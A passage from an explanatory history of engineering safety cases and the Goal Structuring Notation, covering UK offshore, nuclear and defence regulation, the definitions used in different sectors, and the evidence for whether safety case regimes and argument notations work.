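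Their report is good evidence that experienced readers had trouble following real safety cases, but weaker evidence of how common the trouble was. It presents its findings as perceptions and does not give the number of safety cases studied. They were also developing a product to solve the problem they described, and they did not compare readers of narrative safety cases with readers of diagrams.

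### York: from the Safety Argument Manager to GSN

According to the University of York, its first project, ASAM (A Safety Argument Manager), tried to apply Toulmin's model directly to industrial safety cases. The researchers learned that engineers needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, from a claim about the whole system down to individual test results, so they combined Toulmin's ideas with goal-based requirements engineering, in which analysts break a broad requirement into narrower ones. The follow-up project, ASAM-II, tried out the approach with Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace, Lloyd's Register, Logica and York Software Engineering.

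The 1995 paper demonstrated this early form of GSN on an experimental braking system for road vehicles. Three programs each calculated how hard to apply the brakes. One was basic and two were more sophisticated, and a monitor used the most sophisticated result available. For each of 11 data flows, the researchers considered six ways it could go wrong, such as a value arriving late or not at all, which gave 66 deviations to examine.

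They then drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that can cause a hazard. It showed that a wrong value from either sophisticated program could reach the brakes, while a wrong value from the basic program mattered only if both of the others had failed to deliver a result. This led to new goals in the argument: the two sophisticated programs should send nothing when they failed, and the basic program should be built to a particularly high standard because it was the last resort. The goal structure recorded these requirements and the reasons for them. The example shows how an argument can guide a design, but they offered it as an illustration and left readers to judge the method's potential.

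York acknowledges that its early papers lacked an authoritative definition of the notation and that industrial users applied it inconsistently. Kelly, who had joined York as a research student in 1994, addressed this in his 1998 doctoral thesis, which defined what the symbols meant and gave step-by-step instructions for building an argument. Some writers date the thesis to 1999, probably because it also appeared as a departmental report, which the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Library* lists as YCST 99/05.

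Kelly and McDermid also worked on "patterns", which are reusable outlines of arguments. In *Safety Case Patterns*, they explain that they had noticed that engineers in the same field tended to argue for safety in similar ways. A pattern lets an engineer start from an argument that has worked before, but the engineer must still check that it suits the new system.

### A worked example in GSN

Suppose that an oil company wants to show that a platform worker's yearly risk of death from a gas release is below a limit of 0.0001, or one in 10,000. All the figures in this example are invented. The company expects 0.05 leaks a year, or one every 20 years. It estimates that a leak has a 0.02 probability of igniting and that, if it does, the worker has a 0.05 probability of dying. The yearly risk is the product of the three figures:

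0.05 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00005

This is one in 20,000, or half the limit.

SCSC credits Kelly's thesis with a six-step method for building such an argument. The engineer states the main goal, explains its terms, chooses a strategy, explains the basis for that strategy, breaks the goal into smaller goals, and attaches the evidence. For the gas release, the diagram might contain these elements:

| Element | Symbol | What it records | In this example |
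|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | Main goal: the worker's yearly risk of death from a gas release is below 0.0001. Sub-goals: there are at most 0.05 leaks a year; a leak has at most a 0.02 probability of igniting; the worker has at most a 0.05 probability of dying if it does |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the sub-goals support the goal above | Multiply the leak frequency by the two probabilities |
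| Solution | Circle | An item of evidence | Leak records; an ignition study; an analysis of fire and escape |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The scope or meaning of a goal or strategy | The platform, the worker's job and the source of the limit |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Something the argument takes as true | Gas detectors cut the power to equipment that could cause a spark |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | Why a goal or strategy is reasonable | Released gas can kill the worker only if it ignites |

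Two kinds of arrow connect the symbols. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, call them "SolvedBy" and "InContextOf". SolvedBy arrows have solid heads and run from the main goal through the strategy to the sub-goals, and from each sub-goal to its evidence. InContextOf arrows have hollow heads and connect a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications.

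The diagram makes it easy to see what depends on what. Suppose an inspector finds that the gas detectors no longer cut the power. Kelly and McDermid would put a cross on that assumption and follow the arrows to everything that relies on it. The ignition sub-goal and the main goal are then in doubt, but the leak records are unaffected. The engineers can repair the detectors or commission a new ignition study. With the other figures unchanged, the main goal fails if the study gives an ignition probability of 0.04 or more. At 0.05, for example, the yearly risk becomes 0.000125.

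Writing the justification in the diagram also lets a reviewer challenge it. A reviewer may know that gas from some wells contains hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous, so a leak could kill the worker without any fire. The reviewer can then point out that the strategy omits a cause of death that the main goal covers. But GSN does not require every strategy to have a justification, and a reviewer who does not know about the hydrogen sulphide could still miss the mistake.

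The notation can't supply the figures or check that they belong together, either. Suppose that 90% of leaks are small, with a 0.01 probability of igniting and a 0.02 probability of killing the worker if they ignite. The other 10% are large, and the corresponding probabilities are 0.11 and 0.32. Averaged over all leaks, the probability of ignition is 0.02 and the probability of death is 0.05, just as in the diagram. However, large leaks cause more than half of the fires, so the correct calculation is:

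0.05 × (0.9 × 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.32) = 0.000185

The risk is nearly twice the limit. The analyst has averaged the probability of death over all leaks instead of only those that ignite. A reviewer could find this error only by checking how the analyst obtained the figure, because the diagram would look the same.

Practitioners have reported similar limits. Bloomfield and Bishop wrote in 2010 that engineers normally broke claims down "very informally", seldom made the argument explicit, and had little guidance on which claims to make. Rushby adds that GSN does not define its context, assumption and justification elements precisely enough. In the gas-release example, two readers might disagree about whether the detector assumption applies only to the ignition sub-goal or also to the analysis of fire and escape.

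Even a correct version of this argument would not satisfy the offshore regulations, because it does not address ALARP. A risk at half the company's limit could still be too high in law if a cheap valve would halve it again. The engineer would need another goal, stating that no reasonably practicable measure remains, and evidence about the costs and benefits of the measures the company rejected.

All of this reasoning can be written without diagrams. Holloway, a NASA researcher, proposed five text-based notations for safety cases, intended for people who find words easier to follow than graphics.

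### Def Stan 00-55 and the link between nuclear and defence work

While Adelard and York were developing their methods, the Ministry of Defence was trying to control the quality of the software it bought. Bloomfield and Bishop recall that the ministry had found defects in some operational systems. In 1989 it published a draft of Defence Standard 00-55, which required mathematical verification and statistical testing of safety-critical software. In 1991 it added Defence Standard 00-56, a broader standard for whole systems, partly because of attempts to avoid 00-55 by classifying systems as not safety-critical.

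The full version of Defence Standard 00-55 followed in 1997. According to Bloomfield and Bishop, it was the first standard to require a software safety case explicitly. Their company, Adelard, drafted the safety case requirements, so they had a stake in this claim but were also well placed to know what the standard contained. They describe the change as a radical departure that gave contractors some flexibility in justifying their software, which mattered because industry had commented on the interim version. Like the offshore regulator, the ministry now let the company choose part of its method in return for a written justification.

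The revised standard still usually ranked deterministic evidence above statistical evidence, quantitative above qualitative, and direct above indirect. A proof that a program cannot issue a certain command would normally count for more than the good record of the team that wrote the program. The standard also encouraged arguments with several legs, and required contractors to keep collecting and analysing reports of incidents that might affect safety.

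The ministry applies a defence standard through its contracts with suppliers. A supplier that falls short of the standard breaches its contract, whereas an oil platform operator without an accepted safety case breaks the law.

HSE, which enforced that law and required safety cases for oil platforms, also led the early work on IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, but did not carry the term "safety case" over into it. Bloomfield and Bishop observed in 2010 that the standard had no requirement for a safety case, though in 1998 they had noted that a draft required a "functional safety assessment", which they considered equivalent.

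Nuclear work influenced the notations as well as the safety case regimes, so the history does not support tracing the regimes to nuclear and offshore law and the notations to defence. Bishop and Bloomfield wrote in 1998 that ideas from SHIP and QUARC had gone into Defence Standard 00-55, so research that nuclear companies had helped to fund shaped a defence requirement. CAE came out of the same research. York had stronger ties to aerospace, but its researchers had also studied nuclear safety cases and presented an early paper on goal structuring to a conference of nuclear engineers in April 1995.

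Accounts of this history start in different places. The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* traces GSN and a similar technique to academic work on the nature of reasoning. Kelly's *Introduction to Safety Cases* (2011) begins a short history of safety cases with serious accidents, including the Windscale fire, Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash. Rushby starts the history of structured safety cases with the computers in the PWR. These accounts can all be true, because the accidents help to explain why governments and industries reconsidered how they managed safety, while the computers and the academic work help to explain why engineers began to write arguments in a new form.

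Not all nuclear engineers adopted the new form at once. In 1995 a government advisory committee on nuclear safety set up a study group on computer systems. The group's report discussed the principles that should underlie the evidence and reasoning in a safety case for such systems, and how far the British nuclear industry accepted and acted on those principles.

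## From 1998: how the two came to share a name and a definition

In 1998 "safety case" could mean the document that an oil company sent to HSE, or the claims and evidence about the safety of a piece of software. One definition now commonly covers both. It came from engineers who wrote structured arguments, and it spread through a defence standard, the work of Kelly and others at York, and guidance for nuclear inspectors.

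### Seven definitions

When Kelly presented GSN in 2003, he compared definitions from several sectors. He quoted two from the Ministry of Defence, one from its ship safety handbook, JSP 430, and one from its software standard, Defence Standard 00-55. In 2010, Bloomfield and Bishop quoted three more, from Adelard's manual ASCAD, the Health and Safety Commission (which oversaw HSE), and the revised Defence Standard 00-56 for whole systems. The table shortens these five and adds definitions from the 1992 offshore regulations and ONR's guide of June 2026.

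| Source | What a safety case is | What it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore regulations, 1992 | A document containing the particulars that the regulations list | Among other things, that management is adequate and major accident risks are under control |
| Health and Safety Commission, on nuclear sites, 1990s | "A suite of documents" that gives a written demonstration | That risks are ALARP |
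| JSP 430 | A "structured set of safety documentation" | That a particular vessel or piece of equipment is safe |
| Defence Standard 00-55, 1997 | A "reasoned justification based on objective evidence" | That software meets its safety requirements |
| ASCAD, 1998 | A "documented body of evidence" that provides an argument | That a system is adequately safe for a given use and environment |
| Defence Standard 00-56, revised | A "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" | That a system is safe for a given use and environment |
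| ONR, 2026 | "A structured argument, supported by evidence", and also the whole body of documents | That a nuclear facility or activity is safe |

The revised defence definition ends with the same words as ASCAD's, "for a given application in a given environment". Adelard had drafted the safety case requirements for the earlier software standard, so the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence.

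The ministry's main change was to define a safety case as an argument supported by evidence, where ASCAD had defined it as a body of evidence that provided an argument. If a cabinet holds test reports and a ten-page explanation of why they show that a missile launcher is safe, the safety case is everything in the cabinet under ASCAD's definition. Under the ministry's, it is the ten-page explanation, with the reports as support.

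The ministry also required the case to be "comprehensible", which ASCAD had not, so sound reasoning that nobody else could follow no longer satisfied the definition. York's researchers had found this lack of clarity in industrial safety cases and had designed GSN to correct it.

The Health and Safety Commission, by contrast, calls the safety case a "living dossier" that should underpin every safety-related decision the licensee makes. That description depends on there being a licensee who holds a legal duty and keeps using the documents after the regulator has read them. ASCAD's definition doesn't require any particular person to produce the argument, so a student could write one about a household appliance.

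ONR's current definition is close to the ministry's. ONR may have borrowed it, or both may have adopted a phrase already common among engineers. ONR's guidance also has an appendix on structures of claims, arguments and evidence. The licence condition behind that guidance has older wording. As Conlin and colleagues quoted it in 2003, it requires "documentation to justify safety", so the legal duty does not mention the argument that ONR's definition includes.

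### A definition written for contracts

The full requirement appears in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), the fourth issue of Defence Standard 00-56, which replaced an interim issue of December 2004. The safety case "shall consist of" a structured argument under one clause and "shall contain" one under another. The contractor must also record the safety committee's key decisions in the safety case, along with the data and assumptions behind its risk estimates. Such records fit more naturally in a set of documents than in an argument, so the standard partly kept the older meaning.

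A simple system needs less argument than a complex or unfamiliar one. The clause on safety cases does not name a notation, and the contractor agrees the format of its safety documents with the duty holder.

That duty holder is on the ministry's side of the contract. The contractor writes the safety case on the duty holder's behalf, whereas an offshore operator holds the duty itself and sends its safety case to an outside regulator. A company bidding for defence work can propose departures from the standard. The ministry and the company may agree to drop a requirement if this doesn't harm the system's safety or the evidence for it, and they settle disputes under the contract.

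The ministry stated that it had devised the standard solely for itself and its contractors, and it excluded liability for any other use. Complying with the standard does not release anyone from their legal obligations. The standard became the source of a general definition even though it applied only to one customer's purchases.

The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) keeps the definition almost unchanged. It extends "system" to products and services, and adds that the safety case covers the whole life of whatever the ministry is buying, including the procedures and people involved. The ministry's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) repeats the definition for project staff. *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, stresses the "primacy" of the argument and includes an example built from claims, arguments and evidence.

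### The status of the GSN standard

The revised defence standard required an argument but did not specify how to draw it. Kelly's thesis had defined GSN in 1998, but users kept developing the notation, and in 2007 some of them began to work out a common version. The resulting *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (Origin Consulting (York), 2011) lists 25 individual contributors and 16 organisations, including the University of York, BAE Systems, Thales and the Ministry of Defence. Adelard, which had developed the rival notation CAE, also took part, but neither HSE nor the nuclear regulator is listed.

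The document is called a standard, and one part of it is "normative", meaning that it contains rules rather than advice. But the rules only define correct GSN, such as which symbols exist and how arrows may join them. They matter to someone who wants to claim that a diagram follows the standard, and a customer could make them binding by writing them into a contract.

SCSC describes the standard as written "for the community, by the community". Its working group revises it in response to users' comments. The 2018 version clarified the text and made small corrections. Version 3, in 2021, added ways to record how confident the author is in a step of the argument and to show a challenge to a claim in the diagram. The standard also tells readers to rely on their own skill and judgement and disclaims liability for losses, terms that a regulator could hardly attach to its regulations.

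The first version of the GSN Community Standard states that GSN only documents an argument that someone asserts, and that using it does not establish that the argument is true. It says the notation should help developers, assessors and certification authorities understand the argument and agree on it sooner.

The standard also helped to merge the two meanings of "safety case" by treating safety cases as one kind of assurance case. It uses "assurance case" to mean a "reasoned and compelling argument", backed by evidence, that something, whether a single system or a whole organisation, will do what it is meant to do. A safety case is then an assurance case about safety, alongside cases about security and other properties. Bloomfield and Bishop record similar extensions in the 2000s, including reliability cases in defence and "trust cases" for medical computer systems.

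According to the standard, the development, review and acceptance of an assurance case have long been a key part of safety assurance in many industries. HSE accepts offshore safety cases, but the standard's statement is true of that work only if those safety cases are arguments of the kind the standard defines, which the offshore regulations never required.

### Which industries had which

Bloomfield and Bishop wrote in 2010 that military systems, the offshore oil industry, railways and the nuclear industry all needed explicit safety cases. They were right, but their list mixes legal duties with contract terms. For each sector, the next table shows what required the safety case and, separately, what is known about arguments and notations.

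| Sector | What required a safety case | Explicit arguments and notations |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Conditions of the site licence | ONR expects a clear trail from claims to evidence, in any format |
| Offshore oil and gas | Regulations from 1992 | The law requires some demonstrations but no notation |
| Onshore chemicals | Regulations of 1984 and 1999, which call the document a "safety report" | Conlin and colleagues found that the argument often occupied only one section |
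| Railways | Regulations from 1994 | Kelly lists GSN arguments for re-signalling on the Dorset coast and for the Jubilee Line extension |
| Defence | Standards that the ministry applies by contract | The standard requires a structured argument, and GSN is the dominant notation |
| Air traffic control | Goal-based rules that the Civil Aviation Authority first drafted in 1998 | Kelly lists GSN arguments for British military and Swedish systems |

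Kelly's list of early GSN projects has nine entries. Besides those in the table, they include the Eurofighter and Hawk aircraft, submarine propulsion, military sites and the controls of Rolls-Royce Trent engines. None of the nine involves an oil platform, a chemical plant or a civil nuclear power station. He offered the list as a selection, and York's early partners were mostly in aerospace, so other uses may be missing. Still, GSN first spread mostly outside the industries in which HSE or the nuclear regulator could stop an operator from running a plant.

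Railways had both a legal duty to produce safety cases and GSN, but Conlin and colleagues trace the method of building those cases to a British Standard and industry guidance, not to HSE's regulations. The method followed a system from design to operation, with safety requirements for each part. A railway engineer's safety case could therefore meet the legal duty in a form the regulations had not specified.

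Safety cases came to healthcare later. Sujan (2016) compares safety cases across industries and reports recent interest in using them for medical devices, such as infusion pumps, and for health information technology. The interest was in showing that an organisation had managed its risks in a disciplined way, which hospitals or manufacturers could do without copying the offshore law.

### A proposal to replace "demonstration" with "argument"

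In 2003 Conlin and colleagues, engineers who worked with major-hazard law, deliberately tried to bring the two traditions together. Their paper, published in a symposium series of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, developed ideas from expert advice to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. They wanted companies to use their safety cases to argue, with reasons, that their activities were safe enough. They called this an "argument", where the regulations used the word "demonstration".

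Part of their reason was the word "demonstration", which they found defined in the dictionary as scientific proof. They thought the regulations must be asking for a reasoned explanation, because safety science cannot provide such proof. An engineer can predict fairly well when a steel beam will fail, but not how a team of people will handle a complicated emergency.

Their larger complaint was that most safety reports described things without defending them. A company would explain its safety management system without saying why it suited the hazards or was chosen over others. Risk assessments also tended to start too late in the reasoning. An oil refinery might analyse leaks from an alkylation unit that uses highly toxic hydrofluoric acid without discussing whether it could use another process.

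They thought the law was partly responsible. It generally required companies to demonstrate that their technical safety measures were adequate, but let them merely describe much of the rest. The official criteria for assessing railway safety cases distinguished between a "description" of something and particulars that "demonstrate" it, and called for a different level of detail for each.

Conlin and colleagues recommended Toulmin's model of argument, including two elements that the notations had largely left out. A "qualifier" shows how far the reader can rely on the claim, and a "rebuttal" gives the circumstances in which the claim would fail. For a pressure valve, the qualifier might be "almost certainly", and the rebuttal "unless sand has blocked the inlet". The regulator would judge whether the argument was valid and then check whether the facts in it were true. Conlin and colleagues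 also asked whether regulations should set a standard of proof, such as "beyond a reasonable doubt" or "on a balance of probabilities".

This proposal would have been unnecessary if the law had already required a complete, explicit argument and companies had routinely supplied one. The paper is therefore good evidence that, eleven years after the offshore regulations, people close to the major-hazard regimes still saw a complete argument as an improvement to be made. It is weaker evidence of how common poor safety reports were, because its criticisms are general observations. The paper says that safety cases had drifted from the original intention of the regimes and that arguments would bring them back, so it does not present arguments as an idea from outside.

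### Piper Alpha and the phrase "explicitly argue"

Some later writers treat explicit argument as having been part of the regimes from the start. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, a University of York research report, Hawkins (2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale fire, the Flixborough explosion and Piper Alpha. He writes that a requirement for a safety case "to explicitly argue the safety of the system" was recommended to help prevent similar catastrophes.

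Contemporary accounts of Cullen's report on Piper Alpha describe the safety case in different words. On the day it presented the report, the government told Parliament that the safety case was to cover the adequacy of the company's safety management system, the control of major hazards, and arrangements for refuge, evacuation and rescue (Hansard, 1990). Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that each operator should have to "demonstrate" in its safety case that its safety management systems were adequate to make the platform's design and operation safe. Those systems were to set out their objectives, how to achieve them, the performance standards and the monitoring.

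Both accounts are summaries, so Cullen may also have used the language of argument somewhere. But they agree with the 1992 regulations, which also require demonstrations and do not mention a structured argument. Hawkins is right that Cullen wanted operators to justify their safety, but nothing in either summary corresponds to the word "explicitly".

His sentence fits the other two disasters less well, because the nuclear safety cases that followed Windscale were narratives, and the law that grew out of Flixborough and Seveso required a "safety report".

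Kelly's 2003 paper gives an intermediate version of this history. He wrote that after Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash, it was up to operators "to demonstrate that they have an adequate argument of safety". He took "demonstrate" from the regulations and "argument" from York's research. A reader could easily conclude that an inquiry had recommended explicit arguments, though Kelly did not claim this.

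Legal terms have also entered the diagrams. Hawkins illustrates his method with a GSN argument about an insulin infusion pump, where a context box defines "adequately safe" as having reduced the risk from all hazards to ALARP. HSE enforces ALARP as a legal duty offshore, but in the diagram the author chose it as the criterion, and a manufacturer elsewhere could use another without breaking any rule of GSN.

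None of this undermines Hawkins's method, which aims to stop engineers from assuming a system is safe and then looking for evidence to confirm it. The historical claim matters when someone uses it to justify adopting structured arguments, because it implies that public inquiries recommended them. As far as these accounts show, the inquiries recommended something broader.

### Whether every demonstration is an argument

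A defender of the shared definition could reply that the distinction is mostly one of wording. To demonstrate that a platform's refuge is adequate, an operator has to give reasons for that conclusion, and doing so is making an argument. Official guidance on the 1999 chemical regulations, as quoted by Conlin and colleagues, also defined demonstrating this way, as to "show, justify or make the case/argument through the information given". Under the 1992 offshore regulations, too, HSE had to be satisfied with the case that the document "made out".

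Kelly's criticism of existing practice supports the same conclusion. He had seen safety cases with hundreds of pages of fault trees and tables, in which the reader had to guess at "an unwritten and implicit argument". If the argument was already there, engineers only have to write it down to meet the newer definition.

This is right about the logic of demonstration but less convincing as history. Kelly also described prescriptive rules as a third party's expression of a high-level safety argument. By that reasoning, the Victorian rule that every coal seam must have two outlets expresses an argument that miners can escape if one is blocked. If an implicit argument were enough to make a safety case, a mine owner who obeyed the rule would have had one too, and safety cases would be no different from the prescriptive regulation they were supposed to replace.

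Some documents are also safety cases under one definition but not the other. Kelly concluded that a company could have a document called the Safety Case but no safety case, because the document contained no compelling argument. Under the 1992 regulations, a document with the required particulars was a safety case, and HSE decided whether to accept it. Suppose an operator submitted 2,000 pages of accurate descriptions and calculations without explaining how they fitted together. The document would not meet Kelly's definition, but it would be a safety case in law, even if HSE rejected it.

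## What has been measured about regimes and about notations

The evidence about safety case regimes is mostly accident and leak records, risk estimates and surveys. It is hard to interpret because so much changed offshore at once. The evidence about argument notations is thinner, and much of it is what their users say about them.

### The 75% figure

Rushby writes that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the reforms that followed Cullen's report. He cites no source for the figure and does not say which accidents it covers or which years it compares, so a reader cannot check it.

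Those details could considerably change what the count means. A reportable accident is one that the law requires a company to report to the authorities. Counts of these accidents usually include many ordinary injuries, such as a wrist broken in a fall, and very few events that could destroy a platform, which safety cases are mainly meant to prevent. The count would also fall if companies employed fewer people offshore or reported accidents less carefully.

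The baseline matters too. *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, an assessment of the offshore rules, notes that major disasters had forced up the North Sea's fatality statistics. Suppose that ten people die offshore in an ordinary year. A five-year average that includes the 167 deaths on Piper Alpha is then:

(167 + 5 × 10) / 5 = 43.4 deaths a year

If ten people a year continued to die afterwards, deaths would seem to have fallen by 77%, although an ordinary year was no safer than before. This problem almost disappears if the figure is for accidents instead of deaths, because Piper Alpha then adds only one. Rushby's wording suggests that he means accidents, but only the original data could confirm this.

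### HSE's estimate of a 70% fall in risk

A similar figure comes from HSE's interim evaluation of 1995, though nothing shows that Rushby had it in mind. HSE selected 13 safety cases that contained enough data to compare the risk on an installation before and after planned safety work. The expected number of deaths per year across the 13 installations was 4 before the work and 1.19 after it, a fall of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall, or about 2.3 expected deaths a year, and the other ten installations together accounted for about 0.5.

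These were predictions from risk models, not measured reductions in deaths. The second total assumed that the companies would finish the work and that it would be as effective as they expected. The companies also had a reason to be optimistic about their plans, because they produced the estimates for documents they wanted HSE to accept.

HSE warned that the Safety Case Regulations alone were unlikely to explain the reduction, because companies were also responding to other laws, technical guidance, commercial pressures and the disaster itself. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* later reported an estimate that the safety case regime had cut the average risk to each worker by about 70%. The estimate was a forecast, but the article presents it as a result and attributes the reduction to the regime alone.

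By the end of 1995 the industry had spent or committed between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion on changes connected with the Cullen report, and HSE's researchers attributed a little over half of this to the Safety Case Regulations. According to Oil & Gas Journal, about 80% of the total went on hardware. Much of any improvement may therefore have come from better equipment, although preparing a safety case could have helped companies decide what to buy.

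There is more direct evidence that HSE's scrutiny changed installations. By the end of March 1995, it had sent companies 13 notes about problems they had to resolve before it could accept a safety case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. In a limited sample of its notes, almost 45% concerned engineering, 40% hazard analysis and risk assessment, and 15% management systems. Companies' responses included installing or modifying equipment and improving the fire protection of escape routes. These records do not show how many accidents the changes prevented.

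HSE's evaluation also included a survey of 1,102 offshore workers. When asked about the requirement for every installation to have an accepted safety case, 72% said it made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks. But almost a quarter thought safety cases were instructions from HSE to make improvements, and more than a fifth thought HSE was responsible for writing them. Some of the workers' confidence may therefore have rested on a mistaken idea of who wrote the safety cases.

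### Counting leaks

*What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, uses records of hydrocarbon releases instead of predictions. These releases are leaks of oil or gas that can lead to fires and explosions. There were 4,294 releases in British waters from 1992 to 2012, of which 192 were major, 2,003 significant and 2,099 minor.

The researchers grouped installations by type, age, location and water depth, and estimated how the number of releases per installation changed from 1995 to 2011. Their basic model gave a fall of 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period. When they added the oil price, the estimated fall was 0.8% a year in one model and 5.1% in another, and neither was statistically distinguishable from no change. Oil prices rose for much of the period, which makes it hard to separate their effect from a steady trend.

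The timing also fits poorly with a simple account in which the 1992 regulations caused the fall in leaks. When the researchers estimated each year separately, the leak rate stayed within about 8% of its 1995 level until 2004, then fell, and was about 40% lower from 2008 to 2010. If the first safety cases quickly reduced leaks, most of that reduction must have happened before the period analysed. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, but the number of serious leaks was falling, so the estimate probably reflects a problem with that year's data.

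Acheampong and colleagues attribute the overall decline to the commitment of both the companies and the regulator. But they had no leak data from before the regulations, and they could not include each company's safety spending or HSE's inspections in their models. Their basic model showed the downward trend they expected from the safety case regime, but better maintenance or more inspections could have produced the same trend.

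They also say major and significant leaks declined consistently from year to year, which is hard to reconcile with the regulator's account. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* gives a target of cutting these leaks from 113 in 2001/02 to 60 in 2007/08, but reports that they had increased in recent years. It mentions ageing equipment, more drilling around marginal fields and companies' efforts to cut costs. Operators needed safety cases throughout this period, so yearly changes in the number of leaks must have had other causes as well.

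### Large falls without safety cases

Accidents have also fallen sharply after new rules that weren't part of a safety case regime. Rushby cites an 1899 assessment of British boiler laws. Boiler explosions killed 636 people from 1866 to 1875 and 185 from 1886 to 1895, a fall of 71%, even though boilers were running at much higher pressures by the end. Early boiler laws mostly set up inspections and investigations, and sometimes required particular precautions. The assessment attributed the fall to better design, operation and technology, including the drilling of rivet holes.

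*Safety Cases: Success or Failure?* (Wilkinson, 2002) gives the example of another set of rules, the detailed British regulations on power presses. Many people credited these regulations, together with effective enforcement by factory inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents. Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety for the Australian government, doubted that anyone had researched which factors mattered most, but believed the rules would have achieved less without an active regulator.

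Airliner software has an excellent record under guidelines that specify what developers must do, without an explicit argument that this is enough. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious airplane incident had been traced to faulty software, leaving aside mistakes in the requirements given to the programmers. He added that existing practices are undeniably effective but "we do not really know why". These examples show that accidents can become much rarer, or stay very rare, without safety cases, but not that safety cases are unnecessary offshore, where the hazards are different.

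### Tests and opinions of notations

*Safety Case Notations* (Holloway, 2008) rewrote a small GSN argument about a control system in five text formats: ordinary prose, structured prose, an indented outline, a two-column proof like those in school geometry, and nested brackets borrowed from the programming language LISP. The argument was that the system was acceptably safe because its engineers had dealt with three identified hazards and developed the software to a suitable standard.

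The formats make different things easy to see. The outline includes a claim that the primary protection system was developed to "integrity level 4", but no claim that its hazards require that level. The two-column proof gives this requirement its own line, so a reviewer can question it. In the LISP version, the brackets show exactly which claims each piece of context covers, something Rushby finds poorly defined in GSN. But all five versions leave a more serious gap, because none includes an argument that the list of hazards is complete.

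Holloway did not test whether readers noticed such things. He thought an adequate experiment would be very difficult to design, which probably explained why apparently nobody had done one. Researchers would have to decide whether it is worse for a sound argument to fail to convince or for an unsound one to succeed. They would also have to account for readers' preferences for words or pictures. Holloway himself preferred words and recalled that the clearest safety case in his earlier research had been written in prose, but his preference is no better evidence than other people's enthusiasm for diagrams.

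A useful experiment would have at least three groups of readers look for the same deliberate faults in the same argument. One group would read ordinary prose, another structured prose, and the third a GSN diagram. If the structured prose and GSN groups found equally many faults, and both found more than the ordinary prose group, the benefit would come from setting out the structure rather than from drawing it. The ordinary prose would have to be well written, since faults are much easier to find in a tidy diagram than in a muddled report.

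The experiment would also need many participants. If readers of prose found a given fault 40% of the time and readers of GSN found it 60%, then by a standard statistical calculation the experiment would need about 97 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations can spare that many safety engineers, and students may not read safety arguments as engineers do.

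In 2017 Rinehart and colleagues investigated how well assurance cases work by reviewing published work and interviewing practitioners, many of whom were positive. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) lists seven claims that Rinehart's team extracted. The claim that assurance cases organise information more effectively than conventional methods comes closest to what a notation is supposed to achieve. Others, about allocating responsibility, obtaining certification and establishing due diligence, depend on the arrangements around the argument.

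Habli and colleagues point out that the interviews relied on practitioners' own reports and that the publications contained very little systematic empirical work. Someone who has spent a year preparing a safety case may well find the result valuable, but can't know how the same project would have gone without it. Reports of large projects that used safety cases have a similar weakness, and Habli and colleagues describe them as little more than detailed anecdotes.

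In 2020, Graydon built on the 2017 review by proposing more testable hypotheses. Each is a claim that one kind of argument gives a particular person more of some benefit than an alternative does. For example, GSN might help a regulator find more faults than prose does. Habli and colleagues consider these hypotheses useful but think they leave out the type of system and the circumstances in which people work. A notation that helps one team review a small medical device may not help hundreds of engineers maintain the safety case for a nuclear plant.

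Three researchers at the University of York, where GSN was developed, conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. Given where they work, they had little professional reason to exaggerate the problem. They stress that a lack of evidence is not proof of failure. Evidence is hard to gather because few safety cases are public, companies are reluctant to share data, and nobody is likely to pay two teams to assure the same system in different ways. Most other safety activities have not been properly evaluated either.

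They want safety cases compared with other uses of the same money and effort, such as following a detailed technical standard. They also want researchers to study both whether a safety case improves safety and how it might do so. If it works mainly by making engineers study their system more closely, software that writes the argument automatically could remove most of the benefit, even if the finished document looks better.

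Even this paper uses "safety case" in both senses. Habli and colleagues ask whether "a safety case regime" is better than the alternatives, but much of the research they review concerns arguments, notations and software tools.

### The Nimrod review and Leveson's critique

Readers of the two best-known criticisms of safety cases also need to separate the regime from the document, the argument and the diagram. Haddon-Cave's official review of the Nimrod crash, published in 2009, found several kinds of failure. Some were in how people stored and used the document. Staff at RAF Kinloss did not know that the original safety case existed, so a clearer diagram would not have helped them.

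The review also found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. The work became largely a paperwork exercise. Starting from that assumption is an error in reasoning that can lead people to treat a gap in the evidence as a formality, whether they write the argument in prose or GSN.

The Nimrod crash is good evidence that having a safety case is not enough to prevent a disaster. It is poor evidence about whether an independent regulator's veto, like the one in the offshore regime, works, because no outside regulator with powers like HSE's had to accept the Nimrod safety case. BAE Systems prepared it under contract to the Ministry of Defence, whose own air force flew the aircraft.

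In 2011 Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, suggested more generally that safety cases may do harm even if their cost is ignored. One danger is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe may collect favourable evidence and stop when there seems to be enough. Habli and colleagues, who reject some other criticisms of safety cases, consider this one credible.

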